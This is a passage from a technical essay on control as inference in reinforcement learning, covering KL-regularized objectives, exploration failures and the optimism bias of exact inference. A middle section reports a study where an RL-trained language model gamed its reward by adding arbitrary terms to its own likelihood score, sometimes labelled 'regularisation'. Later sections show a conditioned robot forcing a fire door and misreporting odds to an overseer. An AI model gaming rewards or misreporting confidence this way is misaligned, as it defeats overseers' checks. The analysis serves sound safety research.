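A third participant offered a test case in which GPT-3, an early large language model, has to write a 600-token essay praising a company (a token is a word or word fragment). One could draw five essays from the model and keep the most positive, which should give a reasonable essay. One could instead search all possible essays for the best combination of positivity and probability, which would probably give the word "good" repeated 600 times. Even a perfect model of language might make that string more probable than any single natural essay, because the total probability of natural essays is spread over an enormous number of them.

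This is a good objection to searching for one best text, but it doesn't refute the KL result, as the defender of the equivalence pointed out. The KL penalty applies to the whole distribution, so a policy that always returns the same text incurs a large penalty. The example still shows why one can't move the log-prior into the reward and then drop the entropy term.

In a sense, each sample is itself a maximum. *A∗ Sampling* describes the Gumbel-Max trick, which adds independent random noise of a particular shape to every option's score and returns the option with the highest total. That option is an exact sample from the exponential distribution. In our case the score is the reward plus T times the log-prior, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28 × T in units of reward. At temperature 1, the new delivery date leads flattery by 2.7 points before the noise is added, but flattery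 is still chosen 4.3% of the time. At temperature 0.1, flattery leads by 0.63 points and the noise is too small to matter much.

But the noise changes with every draw, so at high temperatures the system doesn't push steadily toward any particular text. Another participant observed that one can describe any procedure as a maximizer by giving a score of 1 to whatever it outputs and 0 to everything else. That description adds no information about the procedure, but the KL description is informative because it contains the reward the designers wrote, including its errors.

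A small calculation suggests that the curse carries over to conditioning. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, where both are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If we condition on a score in the top 1%, the average error of the chosen plan is 1.9. If we condition on the top 10% instead, it is 1.2. Drawing 100 plans and taking the one with the highest score gives an average error of 1.8. In this example, how selective we are affects the error much more than whether we condition or maximize.

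Charlie Steiner takes a similar position in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, which compares RL from human feedback with training a model on rated text and then asking it for text with a high rating. If people regularly get the requested rating, the second method resembles quantilizing and exploits the raters less than a policy with the highest possible score would. The exploitation grows as the requested rating becomes more extreme. Steiner thinks the highest-scoring policies are the problem, whichever method finds them.

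The forum participants also disagreed about what happens at such extremes. One expected a system conditioned on a very improbable success to produce mostly nonsense. The other thought a capable enough system would achieve it, with large effects on the world. The algebra can't settle this because the answer depends on how good the system's model of the world is.

### Which rewards can be evidence

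Every posterior maximizes some KL-regularized objective, but a reward that a designer writes down may not correspond to any event that one could learn about. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) works out what must hold when the update is literally Bayesian, meaning that the prior, the event and the posterior all belong to one fixed probability model.

For a single decision, the condition is

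reward(action) / T = ln[ p(action given event) / p(action) ] + a constant

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information between the action and the event, which measures how much more probable one becomes when we learn the other. When there are several steps, the left side also includes the value of what follows.

The courier arrives on time on 50% of trips by the motorway, 90% of trips by the back road and 62% of trips overall. Conditioning on her punctuality multiplies the probability of the motorway by 0.5/0.62 and that of the back road by 0.9/0.62. At temperature 1, the matching rewards are -0.22 and 0.37. Their difference, 0.59, depends only on how much more likely she is to be on time by the back road. A designer can choose a difference of 5 instead, but the result is then no longer the posterior given punctuality. It would have to be the posterior given some other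 event that is about 150 times as likely by the back road as by the motorway.

The constant is still undetermined. Rewards of 100 and 100.59 lead to the same posterior, and the constant may differ from one situation to another. By watching such an agent, we could learn how strongly it favors one action over another in a given situation, but not whether it considers the situation itself good or bad. Ortega also shows that the rewards can't vary freely with the direction of the update. Punctuality raises the log-probability of the back road by 0.37, and the back road raises the log-probability of punctuality by the same amount. If the agent values a state of knowledge the same way however it got there, the rewards for the two updates must be consistent with each other.

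These results rest on strong assumptions, as Ortega acknowledges, and most trained systems only approximate a posterior. Levine's optimality variable also avoids the restriction for any reward with an upper limit, because the variable's probability is set to whatever the reward requires. The restriction matters when the event is real and the model already represents it.

In that case, genuine inference does add something, because it leaves no temperature to choose. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 with the courier's rewards raises the back road's probability from 44% to 99.4%. That would be the right posterior if she had taken the same route on ten days and been punctual each time, but given a single punctual day, it counts the same evidence ten times.

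### How strongly to condition

At any temperature above zero the prior still affects the result, so the equivalence does not make a mildly conditioned system as dangerous as an unrestricted maximizer. It does mean that the strength of conditioning is a safety choice, and we can compare different methods by how much more likely they could make any single output:

| Method | At most 10 times as likely | At most 1,000 times as likely |
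|---|---|---|
| Keep the top fraction | 10% | 0.1% |
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
| Exponential, rewards from 0 to 1 | T = 0.43 | T = 0.14 |

The last row depends on the reward staying between 0 and 1. With no limit on the reward, no temperature guarantees such a cap.

Wang and colleagues choose the strength by calibration, adjusting the weights on the prior and the reward until the system does best on a small set of questions with known correct answers. They allow a negative weight on the reward, in case higher reward goes with worse answers. On visual question answering and mathematics problems, this made the system more robust to reward hacking while preserving its performance. The method needs some answers that people can check, so it helps less with tasks where nobody can reliably judge the result.

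## The case that a reward is not a likelihood

The two views so far both take the formula p(optimal) = exp(reward) as given, but other researchers object to it. A likelihood is the probability of some evidence if a hypothesis is true, and it can be right or wrong, whereas a reward expresses what somebody wants. Exponentiating a reward produces a number that works like a probability in the algebra but need not represent anyone's belief.

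### What the exponential assumes

The formula needs rewards with an upper limit, so that subtracting the largest reward from all of them keeps every probability at or below 1. Subtracting more also works. If we take another 100 points off every reward, each step's probability of being optimal falls by a factor of about 10^43, but the policy for runs of a fixed length stays the same. The probability of being optimal is therefore meaningful only as a ratio between actions.

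Those ratios depend on the unit of reward, since doubling every reward squares the odds, as does halving the temperature. The robot's quick plan has a return of -1 and the slow one -2, so doubling the rewards raises the quick plan's probability from 73% to 88%. The usual theory of rational choice treats the original and doubled rewards as the same preference, so the preference doesn't determine how much evidence one point of reward is worth. Anyone who exponentiates rewards has to decide that.

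The formula also assigns a probability to an event that nobody can record, namely whether a step was "optimal". No data could therefore show that 37% is too high a probability for a step with a reward of -1. By contrast, we could check the claim that a courier is punctual on 90% of her trips by the back road by keeping a log. Levine admits that the formula may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" at first, and justifies it by the convenient posterior that follows.

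Other functions can replace the exponential. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) accepts any increasing function that maps values to numbers between 0 and 1. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(-reward)), which never exceeds 1. With the logistic function, the quick plan gets 69% instead of 73%. If both returns rise by 6 points, the logistic function gives the quick plan 50.3%, while the exponential still gives it 73%. The same preferences therefore produce different "posteriors" depending on which function the designer picks.

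The choice can affect performance. When *Not all uncertainty is alike* tried the exponential in its own model, the agent did substantially worse than one that never explored. The exploring agent's bonus depended only on total uncertainty, so it didn't distinguish rewards that were changing, which are worth checking again, from rewards that were only hard to measure.

### One unknown route

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020), the best-known critique, distinguishes planning in a known environment from learning in an unknown one. In an unknown environment, the agent has beliefs about the reward from each action, and the probability that a particular action is the best one, given everything seen so far, is a genuine posterior. The exponential formula does not produce this posterior. Practical versions exponentiate each action's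 average reward under the agent's current beliefs, which discards the information about how sure the agent is.

Their test problem is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the delivery robot takes one of 100 routes across the building each day. Route 1 gives 1 point. Route 2 is untried and gives either 2 points every time or -2 points every time, with equal probability, so a single try shows which. The other 98 routes are distractors that give 0.999 points.

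The average for route 2 is 0, so at temperature 1 its weight is exp(0) = 1. Route 1 has a weight of 2.718 and each distractor has a weight of 2.716. The weights add up to about 270, so the robot takes route 2 with a probability of 1/270, or 0.37%. On average, it will take about nine months to try route 2 for the first time and find out whether it is the best route in the building. A route with a known reward of exactly 0 would get the same probability, although the robot would learn nothing from trying it.

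The robot loses 3 points if it tries route 2 on the first day and the route turns out to be bad, an average loss of 1.5 points. If it never tries route 2 and the route is good, it loses 1 point a day, an average of half a point a day. So the robot should try route 2 at once if it has more than three days of work ahead. The formula cannot give this answer because it doesn't include the number of remaining days or what the robot could learn.

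Regret is the total shortfall in reward compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. The regret given below for the soft policy is a low estimate because it assumes that the robot always takes the best route once it has tried route 2.

| Method | Chance of trying route 2 on day one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100% | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 2 |
| Soft policy, temperature 1 | 0.4% | about 136 |

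Changing the temperature doesn't fix the soft policy. An extremely high temperature makes all routes equally likely, which raises the chance to only 1%, and lowering the temperature reduces it further. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that even at the best temperature, regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

### Putting the missing knowledge back

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses the genuine posterior. At the start of each run, the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs, works out the best policy for that world and follows it for the whole run. It then updates its beliefs. It therefore chooses each policy with a probability equal to the chance that the policy is best under the agent's current beliefs. The robot believes route 2 has a 50% chance of being good, so it tries that route on the first day with probability 50%.

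Thompson sampling isn't perfectly efficient, but calculating the most efficient strategy is usually infeasible because the agent would have to consider every sequence of actions, observations and changes of belief. The number of these sequences grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. Thompson sampling can also require a lot of computation in large environments, since the agent has to maintain a model from which it can sample possible worlds.

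O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore propose a smaller repair, K-learning, which keeps the exponential but changes the order of the steps. The agent exponentiates the reward in each world it considers possible and then averages the results. For route 2 at temperature 1, that gives

(exp(2) + exp(-2)) / 2 = 3.76

in place of exp(0) = 1. The difference grows quickly at lower temperatures:

| Temperature | Soft policy's chance of route 2 | K-learning's chance |
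|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.007% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2.2 million | 99% |

Averaging in this order favors the good possibility. That is useful when one try will reveal the truth, but treating ordinary chance the same way means counting on luck. With many states, K-learning approximates the average by adding a bonus to each action's estimated reward. The bonus is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has taken that action, so it shrinks with experience. A schedule sets the temperature. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove a bound on the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the true probabilities of each action being best, so the agent eventually tries any action that might be best.

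The methods were tested on DeepSea, a grid in which an agent finds the only prize by moving right at every step, with a small penalty for each move. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid grew, while the soft method's learning time grew exponentially. The pattern was the same when the methods used small neural networks.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, found that an agent with a correct posterior can still act badly if it applies the posterior one step at a time. Their example is a chain of states whose far end gives a reward of either 1 or -1, with equal probability. At each state, the agent can leave with no reward or move right for a tiny penalty. Moving right is best at every state if the end is good, and leaving is best at every state if it is bad, so the probability that moving right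 is best is 50% at every state. An agent that samples again from this posterior at each state leaves at the first state in half of its attempts, which is the best choice if the end is bad. In nearly all the other attempts, it moves right at least once and then leaves before the end, which is not the best choice in either case. With 20 states, it needs about half a million attempts to reach the end.

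The remedy is to ask at each state which action is best, given that all the actions leading there were also the best ones. Under that condition, an agent that has already moved right once must be in the good world, so it always keeps moving right. It reaches the end in two attempts on average. Thompson sampling achieves the same by sticking to one sampled world for the whole run. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that, averaged over its draws, it visits states and actions with exactly the probabilities that this conditioning gives.

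Computing the probabilities directly is usually infeasible, so they derive an approximation called VAPOR, which in effect gives each state and action its own temperature based on how uncertain the agent is about it. On 57 Atari games, a standard agent with a simplified version of VAPOR matched the unmodified agent's peak score with about half as much play. It needed about two-thirds as much play as the same agent with an ordinary entropy bonus. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) instead add an "uncertainty" variable beside the optimality variable. When uncertainty about an action is high, their agent mostly ignores its unreliable reward estimate and values the action for what it could learn. They prove that the agent's regret is close to the lowest that any method could guarantee.

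These repairs suggest that the objection applies to one common version of control as inference, not to Bayesian methods in general. An agent can treat which action is best as a question of fact and infer the answer, as long as it has beliefs about the reward.

### Why randomness is not doubt

Someone overseeing a robot might want it to stop and ask for help whenever it is unsure. In the problem with 100 routes, an alarm based on the policy's entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many actions, would both miss real uncertainty and signal uncertainty where there is none. The soft policy avoids the untried route 99.6% of the time, as it might if there were solid evidence against that route. It also spreads its probability almost evenly over the other 99 routes, even though their payoffs are known exactly.

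*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents built on language models. An agent may spread probability across several ways of continuing only because they are equally good, and it can be nearly certain about a step that is wrong. The total entropy of its steps therefore doesn't estimate the chance that the task will succeed.

Reward can also distort probabilities that did measure uncertainty. Suppose a language model assigns well-calibrated probabilities of 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, and a reward model scores B 2 points higher for its style. At temperature 1, the posterior probability of B is 83%. This increase reflects no new evidence about the question, but anyone who reads the output probabilities as confidence will think the model is fairly sure of B. Korbak and colleagues valued the spread of a model's answers as a sign of its uncertainty.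 Tilting the model toward reward makes that sign less reliable, even when the KL penalty prevents collapse.

Tarbouriech and colleagues mention safety constraints as one reason to want direct access to the true probability that an action is best. That seems right, but an agent that explores well isn't necessarily cautious. Suppose the bad version of route 2 pays -1,000 instead of -2. Thompson sampling still tries route 2 half the time on the first day, and K-learning at temperature 0.1 still tries it 99% of the time, because the good outcome dominates the average it uses. The best possible policy would try route 2 only if more than about 1,000 days of work remained. The soft policy would almost never try it, simply because the average payoff is now terrible. Where accidents are irreversible, the repaired methods would need a separate safeguard.

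### Writing preferences into a prior

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) uses common notation to compare control as inference with active inference, a theory of the brain that some researchers also use to build artificial agents. Control as inference adds an optimality variable to a model of the world and puts the reward in that variable's likelihood. Active inference puts the goal in the model's prior over observations, without adding a variable. This prior favors the observations the agent wants, and the agent acts so that its observations match the prior.

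Suppose a robot wants to keep its battery charged. Under control as inference, the world model can assign a 30% chance to a flat battery by evening, and the reward for avoiding one is a separate part of the model. Under active inference, the prior over observations makes a full battery probable because the robot prefers it. Millidge and colleagues describe this as a biased model that "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". Control as inference keeps beliefs separate from goals, which is an advantage for an overseer who wants to know what a system expects to happen.

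Active inference scores a plan by how well the expected observations fit the agent's preferences plus how much information the plan should bring, so the agent has a reason to investigate what it doesn't know. Under control as inference, the agent explores only through random variation. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) likewise finds that the usual planning-as-inference methods assign no explicit value to reducing uncertainty.

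However, expressing a preference as a prior can make an agent favor a plan because it knows less about it. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) traces this to the KL divergence between the outcomes an agent predicts and those it prefers. For example, suppose a robot's prior gives 97% to arriving at the right desk and 1% to each of three wrong ones. A familiar plan that almost always ends at a wrong desk has a divergence of 4.4 nats. Another plan also fails, but the robot has rarely tried it and might spread its predictions evenly over all four desks, which gives a divergence of only 2.1 nats. Lower divergence counts as better, so the robot rates the unfamiliar plan higher. Less extreme preferences reduce this effect, and another term in the full calculation partly offsets it.

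In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (October 2026), Kandemir and Çelikok examine whether the information term makes an agent explore well enough. They prove that standard active inference and control as inference both have regret that grows in proportion to the number of runs, so both keep losing reward at a steady rate. This is partly because both choose actions at a fixed temperature, so they never stop taking bad actions.

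Making the agent choose greedily doesn't solve the problem, because information gain shrinks too fast. After n tries of an action, the error in its estimated value is typically proportional to 1/√n, while the information from another try is proportional to 1/n. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 divides the error by 10 and the information gain by 100. An agent can therefore stop trying the best action while its estimate is still too low, and never return to it. No fixed conversion from nats to points of reward prevents this. Kandemir and Çelikok fix the method by taking the square root of the information gain and multiplying it by the range of possible values. With a fixed reward, the guarantee for the corrected method is no better than for methods that count visits. The corrected method has an advantage over some of its competitors when the goals change in response to the agent's data.

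They also note that an active inference agent conditions on its preferences but never updates them. An ordinary prior is a belief that evidence can change. If the robot finds a flat battery every evening, it should come to expect one but not to want one. So the preference has the mathematical form of a prior but isn't a belief, and moving it out of the likelihood doesn't remove the original objection.

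### When a likelihood becomes the reward

Conversely, using a likelihood as a reward has its own danger. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) studied systems that do this, in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*. Their motivation was automated science. Some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have proposed an AI that explains data without pursuing goals as a safer alternative to agents. One way to build part of such a system is to train a language model to write statistical models as programs and reward it for programs that make the observed data probable.

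The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to write programs in the statistical language PyMC that explain three coin flips. Each program's reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the flips, computed from the program itself. Training used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and requested 800 programs per step.

A program whose probabilities add up to 1 can't score above 0, because no probability exceeds 1. A program that treats the coin as fair gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 1/8 and scores -2.08. But PyMC lets a program add an arbitrary amount to its score. If that program adds 10, it scores 7.92 without modeling the flips any better, and its "probabilities" for the eight sequences now add up to about 22,000. Karwowski and colleagues say a program is likelihood hacking if this total isn't 1.

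In both training runs, the eight programs checked at step 5 included such a program. The highest-scoring programs reached the cap of 20, and every program that scored above 3 had added to its own score, sometimes under a name such as "regularisation". These exploits remained a minority throughout the 28 or 29 steps of training. Only 64 of 17,522 working programs in one run and 42 of 17,042 in the other scored above 0. The construct for adding to the score appeared in 4.6% and 3.6% of working programs, while untrained models used any exploit less than 1% of the time.

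The remedy is to restrict the language so that a program must use each data point exactly once, as an observation. It may not add arbitrary terms to its score or add two probability distributions together without rescaling them. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the probabilities in any program obeying these rules add up to 1. Raising the expected score on new data then brings the program closer to the true distribution, as measured by KL divergence.

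The researchers built checkers for PyMC and for Stan, another statistical language. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 exploits in a selected set and accepted an honest program, though Python is too flexible for such a checker to be complete. The rules also forbid some constructs that statisticians use legitimately. Of 1,163 published Stan models, 62% fit the rules with little or no change, and the researchers project that a few additions to the language would raise this to 79.5%.

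These exploits came from maximizing, not conditioning, so they don't show that conditioning would lead to the same ones. They do undermine the hope that a goal is harder to game because it is a probability, since the guarantee came from checking that the numbers were probabilities.

### The defense of the exponential as a convenience

Defenders of the framework can accept much of this argument. Levine calls the choice between a model with optimality variables and one without them a notational convenience, since the calculations are identical. Rawat describes the framework as inference in the sense of "computation, not statistical inference". On this reading, exponentiating the reward is a way to borrow inference algorithms, and nobody claimed that the posterior was the agent's belief about which action is best.

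Treating RL as inference makes any improvement in approximate inference a candidate method for RL, and the same model can be run backward to infer people's rewards from their behavior. *Follow the Winners* (2026) adds that the framework suits deep RL with large amounts of data because its natural regularization keeps each policy update from going too far. O'Donoghue and colleagues themselves agree that algorithms based on the framework are easy to implement and perform extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty. Fine-tuning a language model that already writes competently may often be such a case.

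If the events are only notation, the algorithms still work, and the bound p(harm given success) ≤ p(harm) / p(success) still holds, because it is algebra and applies to any event, invented or real. But this defense doesn't justify reading the policy's probabilities as confidence. Levine also hopes that treating rewards as log-probabilities of events could make them easier to interpret and specify, which would require the events to be more than notation.

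*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) offers a more ambitious defense, deriving the exponential policy from principles of rational choice. But an entropy bonus makes a choice worth more than the average of its outcomes, which breaks a standard axiom of decision theory. The paper responds that choosing differs from having chance decide, because an agent that randomizes for itself keeps the ability to do otherwise, and the bonus is the value of that ability. This reasonably explains why freedom to choose might be worth something, but the size of the bonus can be strange. At temperature 1, the bonus for 100 equally good doors is ln 100, or about 4.6 points, so the agent would rather choose among 100 doors with nothing behind them than have one door with a certain reward of 4.

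## Why exact inference counts on good luck

The exploration problems in the last section arose because the agent didn't know its environment. Exact inference also goes wrong when the agent knows its environment perfectly, if that environment involves chance.

Suppose the delivery robot, which loses a point for every minute, can take a corridor or an old elevator. The corridor always takes one minute. The elevator has a 50% chance of taking no time and a 50% chance of jamming for ten minutes. So the corridor returns -1, while the elevator returns 0 or -10, an average of -5. The robot's model has the correct odds, and its prior gives each action 50%.

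A robot that maximized expected return would never use the elevator. A robot that conditions on optimality uses it 57.6% of the time.

### How luck enters the calculation

Let β(s, a) be the chance that this step and all later ones are optimal if the robot takes action a in state s. Let β(s') be the same chance from the next state s', averaged over the prior's actions there. Then

β(s, a) = exp(reward) × Σ p(s' given s, a) β(s')

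Write Q for the logarithm of β(s, a) and V for the logarithm of β(s'). Taking logarithms gives the rule that Levine derives for exact inference:

Q(s, a) = reward + ln E[exp(V(s'))]

where E is the average over next states. Ordinary RL uses reward + E[V(s')] instead. The exact rule never gives a lower value than the ordinary one, and the two agree only when the next value is certain.

For the elevator, the ordinary rule gives -5, while the exact rule gives ln(0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(-10)), or about -0.69. This is higher than the corridor's -1, and exponentiating and normalizing the two values gives the elevator its 57.6% probability.

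Filtering 1,000 runs by coin toss, as in the earlier two-plan example, gives the same figure. About 184 of the 500 corridor runs survive. Of the 500 elevator runs, all 250 that go smoothly survive, and almost none of the 250 that jam do. The elevator therefore accounts for 250 of the 434 remaining runs, and its jams don't count against it because we have discarded them.

This also limits how much a bad outcome can matter. At temperature 1, the risk of a jam lowers the elevator's score by at most ln 2, or 0.69 points, however long the jam lasts. More generally, if an action goes perfectly with probability p, its risk lowers its score by at most ln(1/p). For an action that works 99% of the time, that is 0.01 points, even if the other 1% of the time it starts a fire that destroys the building. Exact inference therefore gives very little weight to rare catastrophes, which are the main concern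 of safety work.

Hard conditioning has a similar problem. Suppose one route is on time 95% of the time and otherwise ends in a crash, while another is on time 90% of the time and otherwise runs a few minutes late. Conditioning on arriving on time favors the first route because the condition doesn't distinguish a crash from a short delay.

### Conditioning changes the believed odds

Bayes' rule applies to everything in the model, including the dynamics. Given success, the probability of each next state becomes

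p(s' given s, a and success) = p(s' given s, a) β(s') / Σ p(s' given s, a) β(s')

with the sum taken over all possible next states. For the elevator, this raises the probability of a smooth ride from 50% to 99.995%. The robot's choice makes sense given that belief, but the belief is false.

Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can control the dynamics as well as its own actions, and pays a penalty for moving them away from the truth. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give the penalty explicitly. Averaged over outcomes, it is a KL divergence:

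ln E[exp(V)] = the largest value, over all odds q, of E under q of V - KL(q from the true odds)

Leaving the elevator's odds alone is worth -5. Making a smooth ride certain is worth 0 minus a divergence of ln 2, or about -0.69. So the robot plans as if it could guarantee a smooth ride for a penalty of 0.69 points.

The average return under the robot's posterior is -0.42, but the robot actually gets -3.30, which is worse than the -3 it would have got from the unconditioned prior.

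If we count a jam as harm, this affects the earlier safety bound, p(harm given success) ≤ p(harm) / p(success). The bound limits the probability of harm under the posterior, where jams happen in about one in 38,000 runs, while in the real building they happen in 29% of runs. With a single decision, the bound still covers the real rate, because conditioning on success makes no action more than 1/p(success) times as likely as it was before.

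With several decisions, the bound may not hold. Suppose that on 99% of days the way is clear and any behavior gets the parcel delivered. On the other 1%, the robot can deliver only by forcing a fire door, which it would do one time in 1,000 under the prior. The prior chance of a forced door is therefore one in 100,000, and the bound is barely higher. But a robot that conditions on delivery after finding its way blocked will force the door every time, so it forces the door on one day in 100. Correcting its beliefs about chance wouldn't prevent this, because the robot conditions again after the bad luck has happened.

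### Why a lower temperature makes it worse

With a temperature T, the exact rule becomes

Q(s, a) = reward + T ln E[exp(V(s') / T)]

and the penalty for changing the odds becomes T times the KL divergence. At temperature 0.1, the imaginary repair of the elevator costs only 0.07 points. The table compares exact inference with a version that keeps the true odds:

| Temperature | Exact: takes elevator | Exact: average return | True odds: takes elevator | True odds: average return |
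|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.0% | -2.72 | 40.1% | -2.61 |
| 1 | 57.6% | -3.30 | 1.8% | -1.07 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | -5.00 | almost never | -1.00 |

Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on these choices as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1. If a designer finds the robot too erratic and lowers the temperature to make it more careful, the robot will gamble almost every time.

As the temperature falls, exact inference approaches a policy that chooses actions by their best possible outcome rather than their average outcome. Rosas and colleagues use a formula with two parameters, one for how strongly the agent favors better actions and one for how it treats chance. Exact inference gives both the same value. Setting the second to zero gives ordinary averaging over chance, and a negative value makes the agent cautious.

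### Holding the dynamics fixed

The standard repair is to let inference change the policy but not the dynamics. Write π for the new policy and π₀ for the prior. The runs that the robot would really produce have probability

q(run) = p(first state) × product of π(a given s) p(s' given s, a)

and the exact posterior is

p(run given success) = p(first state) × product of π₀(a given s) p(s' given s, a) × exp(return) / p(success)

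We now look for the policy that brings q as close as possible to the posterior in KL divergence. The first state and the dynamics appear in both expressions, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains is

KL(q from posterior) = ln p(success) - [expected return - KL(policy from prior)]

where the last term adds up the policy's divergence from the prior over the steps of a run. Since p(success) doesn't depend on the policy, the best policy is the one that maximizes the expression in brackets, which is the KL-regularized objective. Working backward from the end of the run, the rule for each action is reward + E[V(s')], with a plain average over next states. The soft maximum over actions stays. In the example, the weights are exp(-5) for the elevator and exp(-1) for the corridor, so the elevator's share falls to 1.8%.

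Levine identifies this as structured variational inference because the search covers only distributions that keep part of the model's structure, here the dynamics. Kandemir and Çelikok note that a variational method that also lets the dynamics vary can still bias them toward high-value states.

The repaired policy no longer describes what the robot probably did on the runs that went well, which was the original question. In the example, its runs remain 0.84 nats away from the exact posterior, and no policy can get closer. Without chance, this gap would be zero. Levine calls the departure from plain probabilistic inference "a bit unsatisfying." *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) draws a similar contrast: conditioning on success gives a single update by Bayes' rule, while control as inference with fixed dynamics defines a new control problem that an algorithm then has to solve.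 This supports the view that conditioning is another form of maximizing, at least for the repaired version, because the repair replaces Bayes' rule with an optimization.

Some other corrections are only partial. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues change the inference so that the agent plans for its own best later actions instead of averaging over all of them. Their formula multiplies the reward by a risk parameter and matches expected return only as that parameter approaches zero. With the parameter at 1, the elevator is still worth -0.69 and the corridor -1, so the robot would take the elevator every time. Their approximate method chose better actions than the usual types of inference in highly random test problems, drawn from a set of 5,000. But those problems gave either the full reward or none at the end, so they can't be used to test whether a method ignores how bad a failure is.

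*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* tested whether the same correction remedies what it calls "optimistic inference." In one task, an agent that could see only the squares next to it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The correction raised its success rate from 4% to 89% over 100 attempts. However, the correction works by removing the bonus for spreading probability over actions, so the improvement may have little to do with luck. In a maze with random transitions, the corrected agent averaged 0.18 points, less than the 0.33 the uncorrected agent earned by always choosing the safe exit.

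### Inferring a whole policy

David Tolpin's *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* offers a second repair. It gives each whole policy a weight of

exp(expected return of the policy)

The agent then draws a policy with probability proportional to these weights. This method removes the bias by averaging the return over chance before exponentiating it, whereas exact inference exponentiates the return of each run and then averages. In the elevator example, the weights are again exp(-5) and exp(-1), so the agent takes the elevator with probability 1.8%.

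The paper compares the methods on a one-step problem in which each action pays 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. An action that pays with probability r has weight exp(r) under the new method and r × exp(1) + (1 - r) under exact inference. For two actions that pay 90% and 10% of the time, the new method chooses the better one 69.0% of the time and exact inference chooses it 68.5% of the time. With a prize of 10, the figures are 99.97% and 90.0%. However large the prize, exact inference never goes much above 90%, because it ends up choosing each action in proportion to its chance of winning.

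In problems with one decision, inferring a policy and holding the dynamics fixed give the same answer. The answers can differ when the agent may return to a state. Suppose finishing gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while waiting gives no reward and has an even chance of bringing the agent back to choose again. The policy posterior finishes with probability 73%, but an agent with an entropy bonus does so with probability 55%, because it receives another bonus for choosing at random each time it returns.

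Approximating the inference can also reintroduce a bias toward lucky policies. Tolpin's algorithm simulates ten policies at a time and gives more weight to those that collect more reward. If each policy had its own random slips, the lucky ones would gain weight, so the algorithm makes all ten face the same slips. An experiment removed this feature on a small slippery grid, where the agent started next to a swamp worth -5 and had to reach a goal worth 5. With shared slips the agent mostly moved away from the swamp first, but with independent slips it often took the shortest path and risked sliding in.

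With this method, the agent no longer conditions on a success that could happen, because the exponential of an expected return isn't the probability of any event on a single run. The size of the rewards also still matters, and its effect is mixed. In blackjack, multiplying the rewards by 100 improved the average result from -0.19 to -0.12, where perfect play gets -0.06. In a driving task where a flat tire could strand the agent, the method did better with smaller rewards. On the first of the four test maps, it reached the goal 57% of the time with the rewards divided by five, compared with 47% at their original size. Tolpin attributes the worse performance with larger rewards to the posterior becoming too concentrated, which made results vary widely between training runs.

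### Exponential utility

Economists and control engineers have long studied agents that judge a gamble by the average of an exponential of its return. This is exponential utility, and it can represent either a taste for risk or an aversion to it. Exact inference values chance in the risk-seeking way. For risks that are small compared with the temperature, its value for a gamble is approximately

expected return + variance / (2 × temperature)

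so an uncertain outcome counts in an action's favor. At temperature 10, this approximation values the elevator at -3.75, close to the exact figure of -3.80 and well above its true average of -5.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, worked out the connection for problems with many steps. They replace the KL divergence in the variational method with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a special case. The dynamics stay fixed, and a single parameter determines the agent's attitude to risk. At zero, the method is the standard repair. As the parameter approaches -1, the policy approaches the exact posterior policy, so exact inference lies at the risk-seeking end of the family. Positive values make the agent risk-averse. For the elevator at temperature 1, this gives:

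| Risk parameter | Value of the elevator | Chance of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching -1 (exact inference) | -0.69 | 57.6% |
| -0.5 | -1.37 | 40.8% |
| 0 (standard repair) | -5 | 1.8% |
| 1 | -9.31 | 0.02% |

When the environment contains no chance, every value of the parameter gives the same policy.

*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) extends the result to continuously changing systems, assuming that noise and control act on the system through the same channels. It also connects risk to the type of approximation. An approximation fitted to cover every run that is likely under the posterior is risk-seeking, because those runs include the lucky ones, while one fitted to avoid runs that are unlikely under the posterior is risk-averse, because those include the disasters.

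A designer who wrote -10 for a jam presumably meant it to count as ten lost minutes, and didn't ask for a robot that mostly ignores it. This weakens the case for defending exact inference as a legitimate preference for risk, although Kataoka and colleagues mention exploration and finance as areas where risk-seeking can be useful. The defense also doesn't cover the robot's beliefs. If an overseer asks the robot what will happen, and it answers from its posterior, it will report that the elevator is practically certain to work.

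### Which systems have the bias

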